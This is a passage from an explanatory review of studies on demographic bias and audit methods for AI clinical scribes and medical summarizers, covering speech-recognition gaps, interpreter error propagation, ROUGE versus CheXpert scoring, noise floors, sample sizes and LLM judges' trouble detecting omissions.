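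The researchers compared the scribe's draft of 66,297 note sections, such as the history or the plan, with the clinician's final version. They searched both versions for 251 terms and found at least one in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final sections. In 6.1% of sections only the final version contained a listed term, and in 3.6% only the draft did. Clinicians added 7,253 mentions and removed 4,014. The average length barely changed, from 205 words to 210, so longer notes don't explain the increase.

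Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians' editing can be a net source of stigmatizing language. Whether that is right depends on the term list:

| Term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in final sections |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| unsure | 1,841 | 1,594 |
| failure | 1,507 | 1,663 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| uncontrolled | 577 | 883 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
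| apparently | 38 or fewer | 1,148 |
| refused | 38 or fewer | 167 |
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 |

"Control", "believes" and "failure" make up about 60% of the mentions in the drafts. Many of these must be harmless, as "control" and "failure" mostly were in Himmelstein and colleagues' admission notes. The list also includes "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a common liver disease. The software did not judge whether a term was stigmatizing in its context, so the 21.4% and 24.0% are the shares of sections that contain a listed word. The share with wording that would offend or harm a patient is surely much lower.

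The increase has a similar problem. "States" and "apparently" account for about three quarters of it, and "states" is one of the words researchers disagree about. "Apparently" is a clearer sign of doubt, since "she apparently took her tablets" suggests that the writer isn't sure.

Some plainly negative terms did increase. Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. They also added "unreliable" 13 times, "adamant" 12 times and "poor historian" 11 times, and none of these was among the 30 terms they removed most often. These counts support the conclusion that clinicians add more of such language than they remove, but on a far smaller scale than the headline figures suggest. Some changes went the other way, with clinicians removing "drunk" 13 times.

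Clinicians removed a listed term from only 23% of the draft sections that contained one. This low rate is not worrying, because many of the terms were ordinary words such as "control", which there is usually no reason to delete.

The study does not break the results down by race, gender or any other patient characteristic, so it can't show whether either version treats some groups worse. It also doesn't include notes written without a scribe, so it can't show whether scribes reduce stigmatizing language overall. The researchers excluded 32,034 pairs in which the final section was empty. Clinicians may have rejected some of those drafts, which could have been worse than the ones included.

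### When the software mishears the patient

A scribe can also treat patients unequally before it writes a word, because it depends on speech recognition. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, recorded nurses' home visits in New York City and compared automatic transcripts of what the patients said with careful manual ones. They measured the word error rate:

word error rate = 100 × (S + D + I) ÷ N

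S is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong word, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the manual transcript. In one example, the software made five errors: it turned "cough" into "coffee" and "chest" into "just", dropped "this" and "um", and inserted "actually".

| System | Median error rate, Black patients | Median error rate, White patients | p-value |
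|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general system | 50% | 33% | 0.016 |
| Amazon's medical system | 54% | 37% | 0.0012 |
| OpenAI's Whisper | 75% | 72% | 0.66 |

Both Amazon systems had a gap of 17 percentage points. Whisper's gap was small enough to be due to chance, but only because Whisper performed poorly for everyone.

The likely cause is that developers trained these systems on too little speech from Black Americans, many of whom speak African American Vernacular English. In this dialect's grammar, "my chest be hurting" means that the pain keeps coming back. Software that changes it to "my chest is hurting" would record a recurring symptom as a current one.

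Zolnoori and colleagues recorded 35 Black and White patients but transcribed only ten, five from each group. All 860 utterances come from those ten people, so one or two patients who were hard to understand could have produced much of the gap. But the researchers also cite an earlier study in which commercial systems made nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers, so a real difference is more likely.

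It is less clear how much the gap affects the note. The error rate counts a missing "um" as heavily as a missing "not", and a language model can often work out from context that "coffee" should be "cough". The software was also somewhat worse at medical names such as "Tylenol" for White patients than for Black patients, although there were only 21 of these in all. Short replies such as "no, never" may be the bigger danger, because they are easy to lose and hard to reconstruct. Amazon's general system had an average error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, partly because it attributed them to the wrong speaker.

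Patients who speak more than one language may face similar problems. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch family doctors before and after they began using a scribe. In interviews, the doctors said its summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages, but the researchers did not measure this. Notes contained about 20% fewer symptoms with the scribe than without it, but the researchers did not compare groups of patients.

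### When the interpreter makes the mistake

An interpreter adds another step at which information can change. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or parent, with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Medical students acted out the scripts, and two commercial AI scribes processed the recordings in August 2025.

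| Interpreter errors that reached the note | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| In what the patient said | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In what the clinician said | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In one scene the patient says in Spanish that he doesn't hear well and has ringing in one ear, but the interpreter passes on only the ringing. Scribe B left out the hearing loss. Scribe A recorded "no other hearing problems", which contradicts what the patient said. In another scene the clinician asks about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, but the interpreter leaves them out of the question. Both scribes recorded that the patient denied having them, though nobody had asked him about them in a language he understood.

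Rabotin and colleagues counted such false denials as interpreter errors that had reached the note. Without them, the totals would be 9 of 20 for scribe A and 11 of 20 for scribe B.

These numbers would be more useful with a human comparison. A clinician who speaks no Spanish can write down only what the interpreter says, so nearly all the interpreter's errors in translating the patient's speech would probably reach her note too. Scribe A, however, sometimes recovered details from the original Spanish that the interpreter had left out, such as a child's wheezing in one case and a yellow crust on a rash in another.

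An interpreter's error in relaying the clinician's speech can harm the patient even if it never reaches the note, so the low rates for that speech are only partly reassuring. In one scene, the clinician recommends two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter says every four. Both scribes wrote six, so the researchers correctly counted this as an error that did not reach the note. A patient who followed the interpreter's instructions around the clock would take 6 grams of acetaminophen a day, well above the usual adult limit of 4 grams, and the next clinician to read the note would see nothing wrong.

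## Comparing summary quality across groups of real patients

A subgroup comparison tests how well a model serves the patients a hospital actually treats. The model summarizes real patients' records, and researchers score each summary and compare the scores between groups. Changing a patient's race in a record shows only how the model reacts to that change, while real patients' notes also differ in length, wording and the illnesses they describe. Few teams have made subgroup comparisons for clinical text. The most thorough study, of chest X-ray reports, found differences by race, sex and age, but whether summaries for Black or White patients scored higher depended on the scoring method.

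### How a subgroup comparison works

Researchers first choose which groups to compare, using only what the record contains. UHN Research's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care* points out that information about race is often missing or incomplete. Grouping patients by housing is even harder, because a team would have to read the notes to find the homeless patients. A single hospital also rarely has enough patients with any one rare disease to form a group. In practice, most comparisons cover race, sex and age.

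The next step is to score each summary. Clinicians can check it against the source notes and count the errors, but this is slow, so many teams use software that compares the summary with one a clinician wrote. Automatic scores need checking too. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) had a model grade 103 summaries of data from a cancer care app. The model gave some summaries low marks for completeness, mainly because they didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence.

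The researchers then average the scores within each group, or work out how often a certain error occurs, and subtract:

gap = average score of the best-scoring group − average score of the worst-scoring group

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups depends on how finely researchers divide the patients. If they split men and women by race, the gap can't get smaller. When women score higher overall, some group of women will score at least as high as women overall, and some group of men will score no higher than men overall. The same reasoning applies when men score higher. The gap will usually grow a little by chance alone, so a gap among four groups is not directly comparable with a gap between two.

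Finally, researchers adjust for case mix, meaning differences between the groups' illnesses and records that make some summaries harder to write. Suppose a model averages 0.50 on short reports and 0.30 on long ones for both groups. If 80% of group A's reports are short and only 40% of group B's are, group A averages 0.46 and group B 0.38. The gap of 0.08 comes entirely from length and disappears when researchers compare only reports of similar length. When there are many factors, they can use regression, as the studies of stigmatizing language did.

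An adjusted gap shows whether the model does worse for one group on similar records. But in this example, patients in group B still get worse summaries on average, and a hospital should want to know that too. It makes sense to report both the adjusted and unadjusted gaps.

### Scoring by words and by findings

ROUGE is a family of general-purpose scores that measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The simplest, ROUGE-1, is the number of matching words divided by the number of words in the reference. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

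CheXpert scoring compares medical content instead. Software reads a chest X-ray report and marks which of 14 observations the report contains, such as pneumonia, a fracture or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). One of the 14 is "no finding", and another covers devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Researchers run the software on both the reference and the model's summary, then calculate precision, recall and F1 from the observations that match.

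Suppose the radiologist's summary is "Cardiomegaly with mild pulmonary edema", where edema means fluid in the lungs. Two invented summaries would score as follows:

| Model's summary | Words matched (ROUGE-1) | Findings matched (CheXpert recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly without pulmonary edema | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Enlarged heart and some edema | 1 of 5 | 2 of 2 |

The first summary is wrong about the edema but gets the higher ROUGE score. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a review of the field, describes ROUGE as ineffective for judging whether medical text is factually correct. CheXpert doesn't account for how severe a finding is or which lung it affects, and a summary could call the patient "noncompliant" without scoring lower.

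### Race, sex and age in chest X-ray reports

The main study is *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It uses MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and reports from 2011 to 2016 from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC. In these reports, a radiologist describes the findings in detail and then sums them up in a short "impression". The researchers fine-tuned BART-large, a model from 2019, to write the impression from the findings. They also trained R2Gen to write reports from the X-ray images. They had 102,238 training cases and 1,341 test cases.

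They compared women with men, Black patients with White patients, and patients under 65 with older ones:

| Comparison | Higher ROUGE scores | Higher CheXpert scores, in most comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Women |
| Race | Black patients | White patients |
| Age | Under 65 | 65 and over |

The ROUGE differences were statistically significant both for summaries and for reports written from images. The CheXpert pattern held in 15 of 18 comparisons (precision, recall and F1 for each attribute in both tasks). Only women scored higher on both measures. A developer using only ROUGE would have concluded that the model served Black patients better, while one using only CheXpert would have concluded the opposite.

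The choice of measure matters for predictions too. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman and Hashem (2026) used MIMIC-IV to test several methods for making predictions of death in intensive care fairer. The same method could look quite different depending on whether they judged it by accuracy, the share of deaths it predicted or its false alarms.

To illustrate the difference between men and women, Chen and colleagues present a man and a woman who both had an enlarged heart and edema. The model included both findings in the woman's impression but omitted the enlarged heart from the man's. The omission is serious, but the researchers picked the pair as an example, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

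They also combined the attributes in pairs and found significant differences in 16 of 18 comparisons. On CheXpert scores, the gap between Black men and White women was larger than the gap by race or by sex alone. The researchers call this a compounded bias, but the result doesn't show that being both Black and male brings any further disadvantage. If men score lower than women and Black patients score lower than White patients, Black men will usually score lowest because the two differences add up. The comparison also rests on few people. If the test cases had the same racial mix as the training data, about 260 concerned Black patients, and perhaps half of those were men.

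The racial comparison leaves out Asian and Hispanic patients. White and Black patients made up about 63% and 19% of the training data, and the researchers did not compare the remaining 17% or so.

A newer system that writes chest X-ray reports from images may perform more evenly across groups. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) compares its system's scores by sex, age and race on a composite of automatic measures, where higher is better, and finds no statistically significant differences. Reports for White and non-White men scored almost the same (1.03 and 1.04), but reports for White women scored 1.13 and those for non-White women 0.92. A gap that large could be due to chance, but the test doesn't rule out a real difference, so the paper's conclusion that the system performs equitably is too strong.

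### Why the two scores disagree

Chen and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the reference texts. ROUGE scores were lower when the reference was longer (correlation −0.21), probably because the model had more to reproduce. CheXpert scores were higher when the reference contained more positive findings (correlation 0.26). The researchers take this to mean that the model tends to write about diseases.

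In their example, older patients' references averaged 62.89 words and 5.13 findings, compared with 60.23 words and 5.01 findings for younger patients. Longer references should lower older patients' ROUGE scores, and more findings should raise their CheXpert scores, which matches the results.

The same reasoning could explain the racial pattern if Black patients' references were shorter and contained fewer findings, but the researchers don't show that they were. The only medical difference by race they mention is that Black patients were 7% more likely to be diagnosed with pneumonia, which would add findings and should raise their CheXpert scores. The explanation is plausible for race, but the evidence for it is indirect.

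This explanation is probably incomplete for age too. Correlations of −0.21 and 0.26 mean that length accounts for about 4% of the variation in ROUGE scores between reports, and the number of findings for about 7% of the variation in CheXpert scores. The two age groups differ by less than three words and about a tenth of a finding, so these factors alone would produce only a tiny gap. The explanation also concerns reports written from images, so it may not apply to summaries of existing text.

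Chen and colleagues suggest a third factor, the number of training cases, because larger groups tended to have higher ROUGE scores (a correlation of 0.26). This can't explain the racial gap in ROUGE, because White patients had more than three times as many training cases as Black patients and their summaries still scored lower.

The preprint's training counts for age don match its percentages. It lists 46,336 training cases for patients under 65 and 55,902 for older patients, which is 45% and 55% of the total, but it prints the percentages the other way round. It then uses those percentages to argue that older patients had lower ROUGE scores because they had fewer training cases. That explanation works only if the counts are printed next to the wrong age groups. If the counts are right, older patients scored lower despite having more training cases. Either way, the mistake doesn't affect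 the scores or the argument about length.

In an audit, the effect of length could make the group with the poorest documentation appear to get the best summaries. If clinicians write shorter summaries for one group because they investigate or explain less, the model has less to reproduce and its ROUGE score may rise. Amiri and colleagues, for example, found fewer medical decisions in the discharge summaries of patients who weren't proficient in English. A model might match those summaries more easily without serving the patients better.

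Scoring a model's summary against a clinician's rewards the model for repeating the clinician's wording, as training does. A summary that explains why a patient missed appointments may therefore score lower than one that copies "noncompliant".

### Training on the hardest cases

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train the model mainly on the cases it handles worst. Ordinary training adjusts the model after each small batch of cases, using every case in the batch. Their method first scores each case for difficulty and then uses only the most difficult ones.

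The difficulty score has two parts. One is the usual loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the reference. The other is a ranking loss. The researchers prepare several candidate texts for each case and sort them by their ROUGE and CheXpert scores. The model should give each candidate a clearly higher score than the next one down, and it incurs a penalty when it doesn't:

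penalty = max(0, margin − model's score for the better text + model's score for the worse text)

If the margin is 0.10 and the model gives the better text a score of 0.50 and the worse one 0.45, the penalty is 0.05. The ranking loss is the sum of the penalties for all neighboring candidates. Because the order depends partly on CheXpert scores, this loss pushes the model to get the findings right as well as the words.

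Chen and colleagues describe the method as focusing on underserved groups, but the formula doesn't include race, sex or age. It selects difficult cases whoever the patient is, so it helps a group only if that group has more of these cases. Hospitals with incomplete data on race could train a model this way without knowing which group each patient belongs to, but they would still need that data to check whether the method had worked.

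The method might also help patients with rare diseases, whose records are probably difficult for a model, though the researchers didn't test this. But a case can also be difficult because the clinician's summary contains something the notes don't support, as many hospital courses do. Training a model harder on those cases could teach it to guess.

In the X-ray tasks, the method reduced the gaps by 35% on average. A reduction of that size would still leave about 0.020 of a 0.030 gap. Across all the experiments, the researchers report reductions of more than 30%, while accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%. Most of the differences between combined groups, such as Black men and White women, were no longer significant.

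It is not entirely clear what shrank. In one place, the researchers define the gap as the best group's score minus the worst group's. Their formal definition is different:

gap = average of |score of case i in group 1 − score of case i in group 2|

If i stands for individual patients, this formula doesn't measure a gap between groups, because it pairs the first man with the first woman for no reason. Suppose two men score 0.2 and 0.6 and two women score 0.6 and 0.2. Both groups average 0.4, but the formula gives a gap of 0.4. A method that made all the scores more alike would lower this number even if one group stayed just as far behind. The problem is smaller if i stands for runs of the whole experiment, which the researchers repeated at least five times. The differences were no longer statistically significant in most of the combined groups, which suggests that at least some of the improvement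 was real.

The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, oversampling, which means repeating cases from the smaller group until the groups are equal in size. They added male cases to match the number of female cases, but the gap persisted. Men already made up 49% of the training data, so this added only about 1,700 cases, an increase of around 3%, and was unlikely to make much difference. Oversampling Black patients, who would have needed more than three times as many cases to match White patients, would have been a more informative test. The result shows that unequal numbers did not cause the gap between men and women, but it provides little evidence about oversampling in general.

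Chen and colleagues published the study in *Nature Computational Science* in April 2025, but its models were already old. They also found gaps in a larger language model, Llama 2 13B, and their method reduced them. They used that model only to summarize research papers, where the groups are the people or animals studied, so the evidence on patients' reports comes from the smaller models. The method also changes how a model is trained, so a hospital that uses a general model with written instructions can't apply it.

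### Conversations, incident reports and research abstracts

Three smaller studies compare groups in related tasks. In *Towards Fairness in Classifying Medical Conversations into SOAP Sections*, Ferracane and Konam (2021) tested a model that sorts each remark in a consultation into a section of a SOAP note, or into none if it is small talk. An AI scribe has to do similar sorting. They worked at Abridge, a medical AI company, and used 5,000 recorded conversations from a collection of 63,000.

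They compared 18 disadvantaged groups with more advantaged ones for each of the five categories and judged each of the 90 comparisons by three measures. The advantaged group did clearly better in seven comparisons, each time on only one measure, and some of those seven results may well be due to chance.

Omissions from the plan section mattered most, because a missed remark there could mean a missing prescription or follow-up visit. For each group, the researchers took the remarks the model had left out of the plan and calculated what share belonged there. They divided the advantaged group's share by the disadvantaged group's. A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and they treated any ratio below 0.8 as a disparity, using a threshold based on US employment guidelines.

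The ratio for Asian patients compared with White patients was 0.69, so this kind of error was about 1.4 times as common for Asian patients. Asian patients had more visits to heart and eye specialists, and the model did worse on those visits for everyone. When the researchers removed these visits from the Asian group, the ratio rose to 0.83. This is a case-mix effect, although a fairer adjustment would have removed the same visits from both groups.

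For Hispanic women compared with White men, removing visits to allergists raised the ratio from 0.71 to 0.82. Visit type is a less convincing explanation here, because the model did worse on allergist visits only for Hispanic patients. When the model does worse for one group on the same kind of visit, the kind of visit shows where the gap is but doesn't explain it.

For uninsured patients, the ratio in the examination results section went from 0.67, a clear disadvantage, to 1.71, a clear advantage, after the researchers removed visits to infectious disease specialists. Those visits accounted for about 6% of the group's remarks, so the original figure must have depended on very little data.

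The study is a useful example of why case mix matters. It is weaker evidence about today's AI scribes, because its model was poor by current standards (its F1 score for the plan section was about 25 out of 100) and sorted remarks rather than writing notes. The study's patient groups included people in prison and in nursing homes, but not homeless people.

In *Intelligent Multi-Document Summarisation for Extracting Insights on Racial Inequalities*, Cosma, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used 188 British reports on cases where maternity care had gone wrong. They grouped similar sentences from different reports and had BART summarize each group. They knew the mother's ethnicity for only 76 reports. Summaries of reports about White British women scored lowest on relevance (0.40, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 for other ethnic groups) and coherence (0.18, compared with 0.42 to 0.65).

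These numbers are hard to trust. Relevance and coverage are defined differently, but each ethnic group has identical scores for the two. Average coverage is 0.07 in the main results but between 0.40 and 0.97 in the comparison by ethnicity. The main results also include a readability score of about 189, although the formula's maximum is about 121.

Even if the scores are correct, the amount of text could explain the low coverage of White British women's reports. Coverage is the share of the original's distinct words that appear in the summary, so a summary of a given length will cover less of a longer text, and the White British group had the most text. The study offers little evidence about patient records in any case, because each summary combines sentences about several women and describes what staff did.

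In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep details about age when summarizing medical research. They used 44 systematic reviews, each pooling the results of many studies on children, adults or older adults. For each review, three models each generated a summary from the abstracts of the included studies, and the researchers compared these summaries with the review's own abstract.

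Their Demographic Salience Score starts from the share of the age terms in the review's abstract that also appear in the model's summary, such as "adults aged 18–35". It then subtracts a penalty for age terms that the review's abstract doesn't support, and another for summaries that are too long. The first part is the easiest to interpret:

| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
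| GPT-4.1 nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

All three models kept the fewest age terms for adults, perhaps because they treat adulthood as the default and omit it. But each age group has only 14 or 15 reviews, and the researchers tested whether the models differed within each age group, not whether the age groups differed. The adult result may therefore be chance, at least for GPT-4.1 nano.

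Telling the models which age group the studies covered didn't reliably help. It raised Qwen's figure for adults from 78% to 93% but lowered GPT-4.1 nano's from 81% to 62%. Qwen also added more unsupported age terms. The size of that increase is uncertain because some of the published shares of unsupported terms are above 1, which is impossible.

The results are about research abstracts, so they don't show that models drop a patient's age from a hospital summary, but the method would transfer well. A team could list the facts that matter for a group of patients, such as a current shelter address or a rare diagnosis, and count how many appear in the summaries. This would measure what Chen and colleagues' scores miss. If the team took the facts from the notes, the clinician's summary wouldn't need to be free of bias.

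### Discharge summaries

In 2025 and 2026, several teams evaluated AI-written discharge summaries, but nobody seems to have published a comparison by patients' race, sex or housing. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco without knowing whether a model or a physician had written them. The study compared the model with the physicians but did not compare groups of patients. Williams and colleagues, whose 100 emergency visits included few patients from smaller minority groups, write that checks for racial and gender bias must come before clinical use.

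Some studies that appear to address the question measure something else. Clinicians at a London hospital rated how "bias-free" each of Ahmad and colleagues' cancer summaries was, meaning free of stigmatizing or culturally insensitive statements, and almost all the ratings were high. But a reviewer who reads one summary at a time can't see that another group's summaries contain more detail. Gemma's statement that a woman was independent "despite her limitations" would probably have passed. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares demographic groups, but they are groups of readers whose reactions the models are meant to imitate.

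A comparison of discharge summaries would also need a better score than overlap with the clinician's text. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) points out that clinicians combine facts from the notes with their own inferences and plans for after the stay, and it recommends scoring the two kinds of content separately. If clinicians leave more out of one group's notes and add it only at discharge, that group's summaries will score lower on overlap even if the model summarizes the notes perfectly, because the model can't reproduce information the notes don't contain.

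Hospitals that already use these tools could, with little extra work, compare how often physicians reject drafts for different groups of patients. TechTarget reports on a ten-week pilot, covering 384 discharges, in which a model drafted hospital course summaries every night and physicians decided whether to use them. Physicians used the drafts in 57% of cases. If physicians rejected drafts more often for homeless patients or patients who needed an interpreter, the hospital would know which summaries to review first.

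## What makes an audit reliable

An audit of a summarizer can report a false gap between patient groups or miss a real one. The causes are mostly well understood, and an auditor can correct for or at least measure them.

### Random variation

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so an auditor who changes a patient's race and gets a different summary needs to know how often the summary would have changed anyway. This baseline, called the noise floor, is how much a model's output varies between repeated runs or harmless rewordings of the input when no patient attribute changes.

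In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used FairMedAgent, their software for testing models that handle a case in several steps. The models rated urgency, ordered tests, decided on admission and prescribed pain relief in 16 invented cases. The researchers ran each case up to ten times with identical wording and counted how often two runs differed on six yes-or-no decisions.

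Repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, the study's main model, gave different answers in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, though the instructions gave no criteria for advising caution. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and small models had both the lowest and the highest rates. An auditor therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured for one model or decision applies to another.

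A small pilot in the same study shows how easily noise can pass for bias. When the researchers described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, 6 of 24 decisions changed. When they ran the original description again, 5 of 24 changed. (An accidental rewording of one prompt may have affected both figures.)

It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if changing the patient's race alters its answers no more often than the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is wrong. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, two runs on the same text disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When the auditor compares two versions of a record, the expected rate of disagreement is:

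rate of changed answers = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in the probability of "yes")²

Suppose a model admits a patient in 60% of runs when the record says "White" and 70% when it says "Black". Two runs on the same record would disagree 48% of the time for the White version and 42% for the Black version, so the average noise floor is 45%. When the race is changed between runs, the expected rate of disagreement is 46%. A real difference of 10 percentage points in admissions therefore raises disagreement only one point above the average floor. An auditor who measured only the White version's floor would see no sign of bias, because 46% is below 48%.

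The direction of the changes is more informative. In this example, only the Black version would be admitted in 28% of pairs, and only the White version in 18%. An auditor can test whether answers change more often in one direction, which takes only one run per version if there are enough cases. Four changed answers are too few, because even if all four change in the same direction, the p-value is 0.125.

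The same arithmetic works for summaries once the auditor asks a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether the summary names the patient's porphyria.

Reducing a model's randomness helps, but not always enough. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero removed all disagreement between runs in three of four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A model hosted by an outside company still gave different answers across runs in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise (95% interval 18 to 64). A hospital that uses the default temperature should also audit at that temperature, because the model may behave differently at zero.

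### Small groups

The number of patients an audit needs depends on the size of the gap it is meant to detect and on how much scores vary between patients. For two groups of equal size:

patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gap)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. If the standard deviation of ROUGE, the word-overlap score, is 0.12, an audit needs about 565 patients per group to detect a gap of 0.02. It needs four times as many to detect a gap half that size.

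For a condition that affects 1 in 2,000 patients, finding 565 of them would take about 1.1 million records. If the auditor compares them with all the other patients instead of an equal number, about 283 are enough, but that still means searching more than half a million records. MIMIC-IV, with its roughly 365,000 people, would contain about 180 such patients. A random test set of 1,000 records has a 61% chance of containing none:

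(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

An auditor can select records by diagnosis instead of at random, or treat all rare diseases as one group. In the MIMIC-IV sample that Eiz AlDin and colleagues checked, about one patient in seven had a rare disease, so about 3,900 records would include 565 of these patients. An average across all rare diseases could still hide poor summaries for one of them.

When an audit covers only a handful of patients, looking for specific serious errors makes more sense than comparing average scores. If the summaries of 20 patients with porphyria all keep the diagnosis, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model drops it in fewer than about 14% of such cases. That limit is still high, but it is more useful than an average ROUGE score.

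Counterfactual tests of race and gender need fewer records because they compare each record with an altered copy of itself. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 113 records are enough to detect the same gap of 0.02.

### Many comparisons

An audit that compares five pairs of groups on four measures makes 20 comparisons. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is:

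1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Tests on the same patients are not fully independent, so the true chance is usually somewhat lower, but it is still far above 5%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each result would need a p-value below 0.0025. This makes real gaps harder to detect, so the audit would need about 1,075 patients per group instead of 565. A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags.

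Bellibatlu and colleagues made 15 comparisons to see whether pairs of models ranked the six decisions similarly by how much each decision varied. Two models from the same company ranked them similarly (p = 0.017), but this result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

An auditor can avoid much of the problem by naming one or two main comparisons before seeing any results. The auditor can still use the other comparisons to identify possible biases, then check for them in new records.

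### Wrong and missing labels

An audit by race relies on the race in each patient's record, which may be wrong or missing. It was missing for nearly half the patients in Hulchafo and colleagues' study of births. An error rate from one hospital may not apply to another, so an auditor should measure errors at the hospital being audited by asking a sample of patients how they identify and comparing their answers with the record.

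Random errors in recorded group membership make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are equal in size and 10% of each is recorded as belonging to the other. A true gap of 0.02 then appears as 0.016, and detecting it takes about 883 patients per group.

Recording patients in the wrong group distorts results more for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of patients and 5% of all patients are misrecorded at random, about a third of those recorded in the small group don't belong there. The gap of 0.02 would then appear as about 0.013. Errors that are not random, such as those made when staff guess a patient's race from her name, could make the gap look larger or smaller.

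Housing poses a different problem, because homeless patients whose notes don't mention their homelessness are counted as housed. Suppose 2% of patients are homeless and the record shows this for half of them. The other half make up only about 1% of the housed group, so they hardly change its average. But the homeless group is half its true size, and the patients in it may differ from other homeless patients, perhaps because their homelessness was obvious or a social worker saw them.

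An audit also doesn't penalize a summary for omitting homelessness that nobody recorded. If the audit finds no gap, it shows only that the model summarizes the notes of patients recorded as homeless as well as everyone else's. The auditor should label the groups "recorded as homeless" and "not recorded as homeless", and ask a sample of patients directly about their housing. Their answers may still be inconsistent, as answers were in Wang and colleagues' two surveys.

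### Flawed reference summaries

Many automatic scores compare the model's summary with a clinician's, but most facts in clinicians' summaries may not be in the notes. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* examines physicians' discharge summaries for 200 MIMIC-III admissions, split into 33,522 separate facts. A model compared each fact with the notes from the stay and rated only 18.8% as fully supported.

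The unsupported facts were not necessarily wrong, because physicians add their own inferences and plans at discharge. The check was also strict, and a fact counted as unsupported if the notes lacked even one meaningful detail of it. By this measure, a summarizer that captured every supported fact would match less than a fifth of the physician's summary.

The researchers also had two models summarize the same notes. Llama 3.3 70B captured 33% of the physicians' supported facts, and Med42, a medical model, captured 43%. ROUGE-L scores correlated only weakly with agreement on supported facts (0.10 for Llama and 0.21 for Med42) and more strongly with agreement on unsupported ones (0.49 and 0.42). A model may therefore raise its ROUGE-L score partly by guessing what physicians tend to write.

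The reference notes used to test AI scribes have similar flaws. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. They found material discrepancies in every note, averaging 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. More than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" in the transcript became a definite diagnosis in the note.

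An auditor can avoid this problem by taking the facts from the notes or transcript instead of the clinician's summary. When Fox and colleagues tried this on consultations they had written themselves, their software recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed.

Deciding which facts matter is harder. Two models rated the importance of the same details and barely agreed (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, agreement rose to 0.66, but the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of details. A physician and an independent clinician later applied the same criteria to other findings, and their ratings never differed from the software's by more than one grade.

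### Missing facts

Even with a good list of facts, someone has to check each summary, and hospitals increasingly use another model as the judge. Fox and colleagues tested how well such judges notice omissions. They made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in the other 202 they added or changed something. They then tested eight versions of a judge, varying what they told it to check, how it answered and how many times they asked it.

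The judges rated notes with added or altered content below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with omissions, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. They did no better when they saw one note at a time, as they would in a hospital. The two judge versions that flagged the most omissions flagged 40% to 42% of incomplete notes, but also 32% of complete ones.

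The likely reason is that an added statement gives the judge something to compare with the transcript, while a missing one leaves nothing to look at. Better instructions and repeated votes did not solve the problem. What helped was to list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether each was in the note:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes it wrongly flagged |
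|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks all the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

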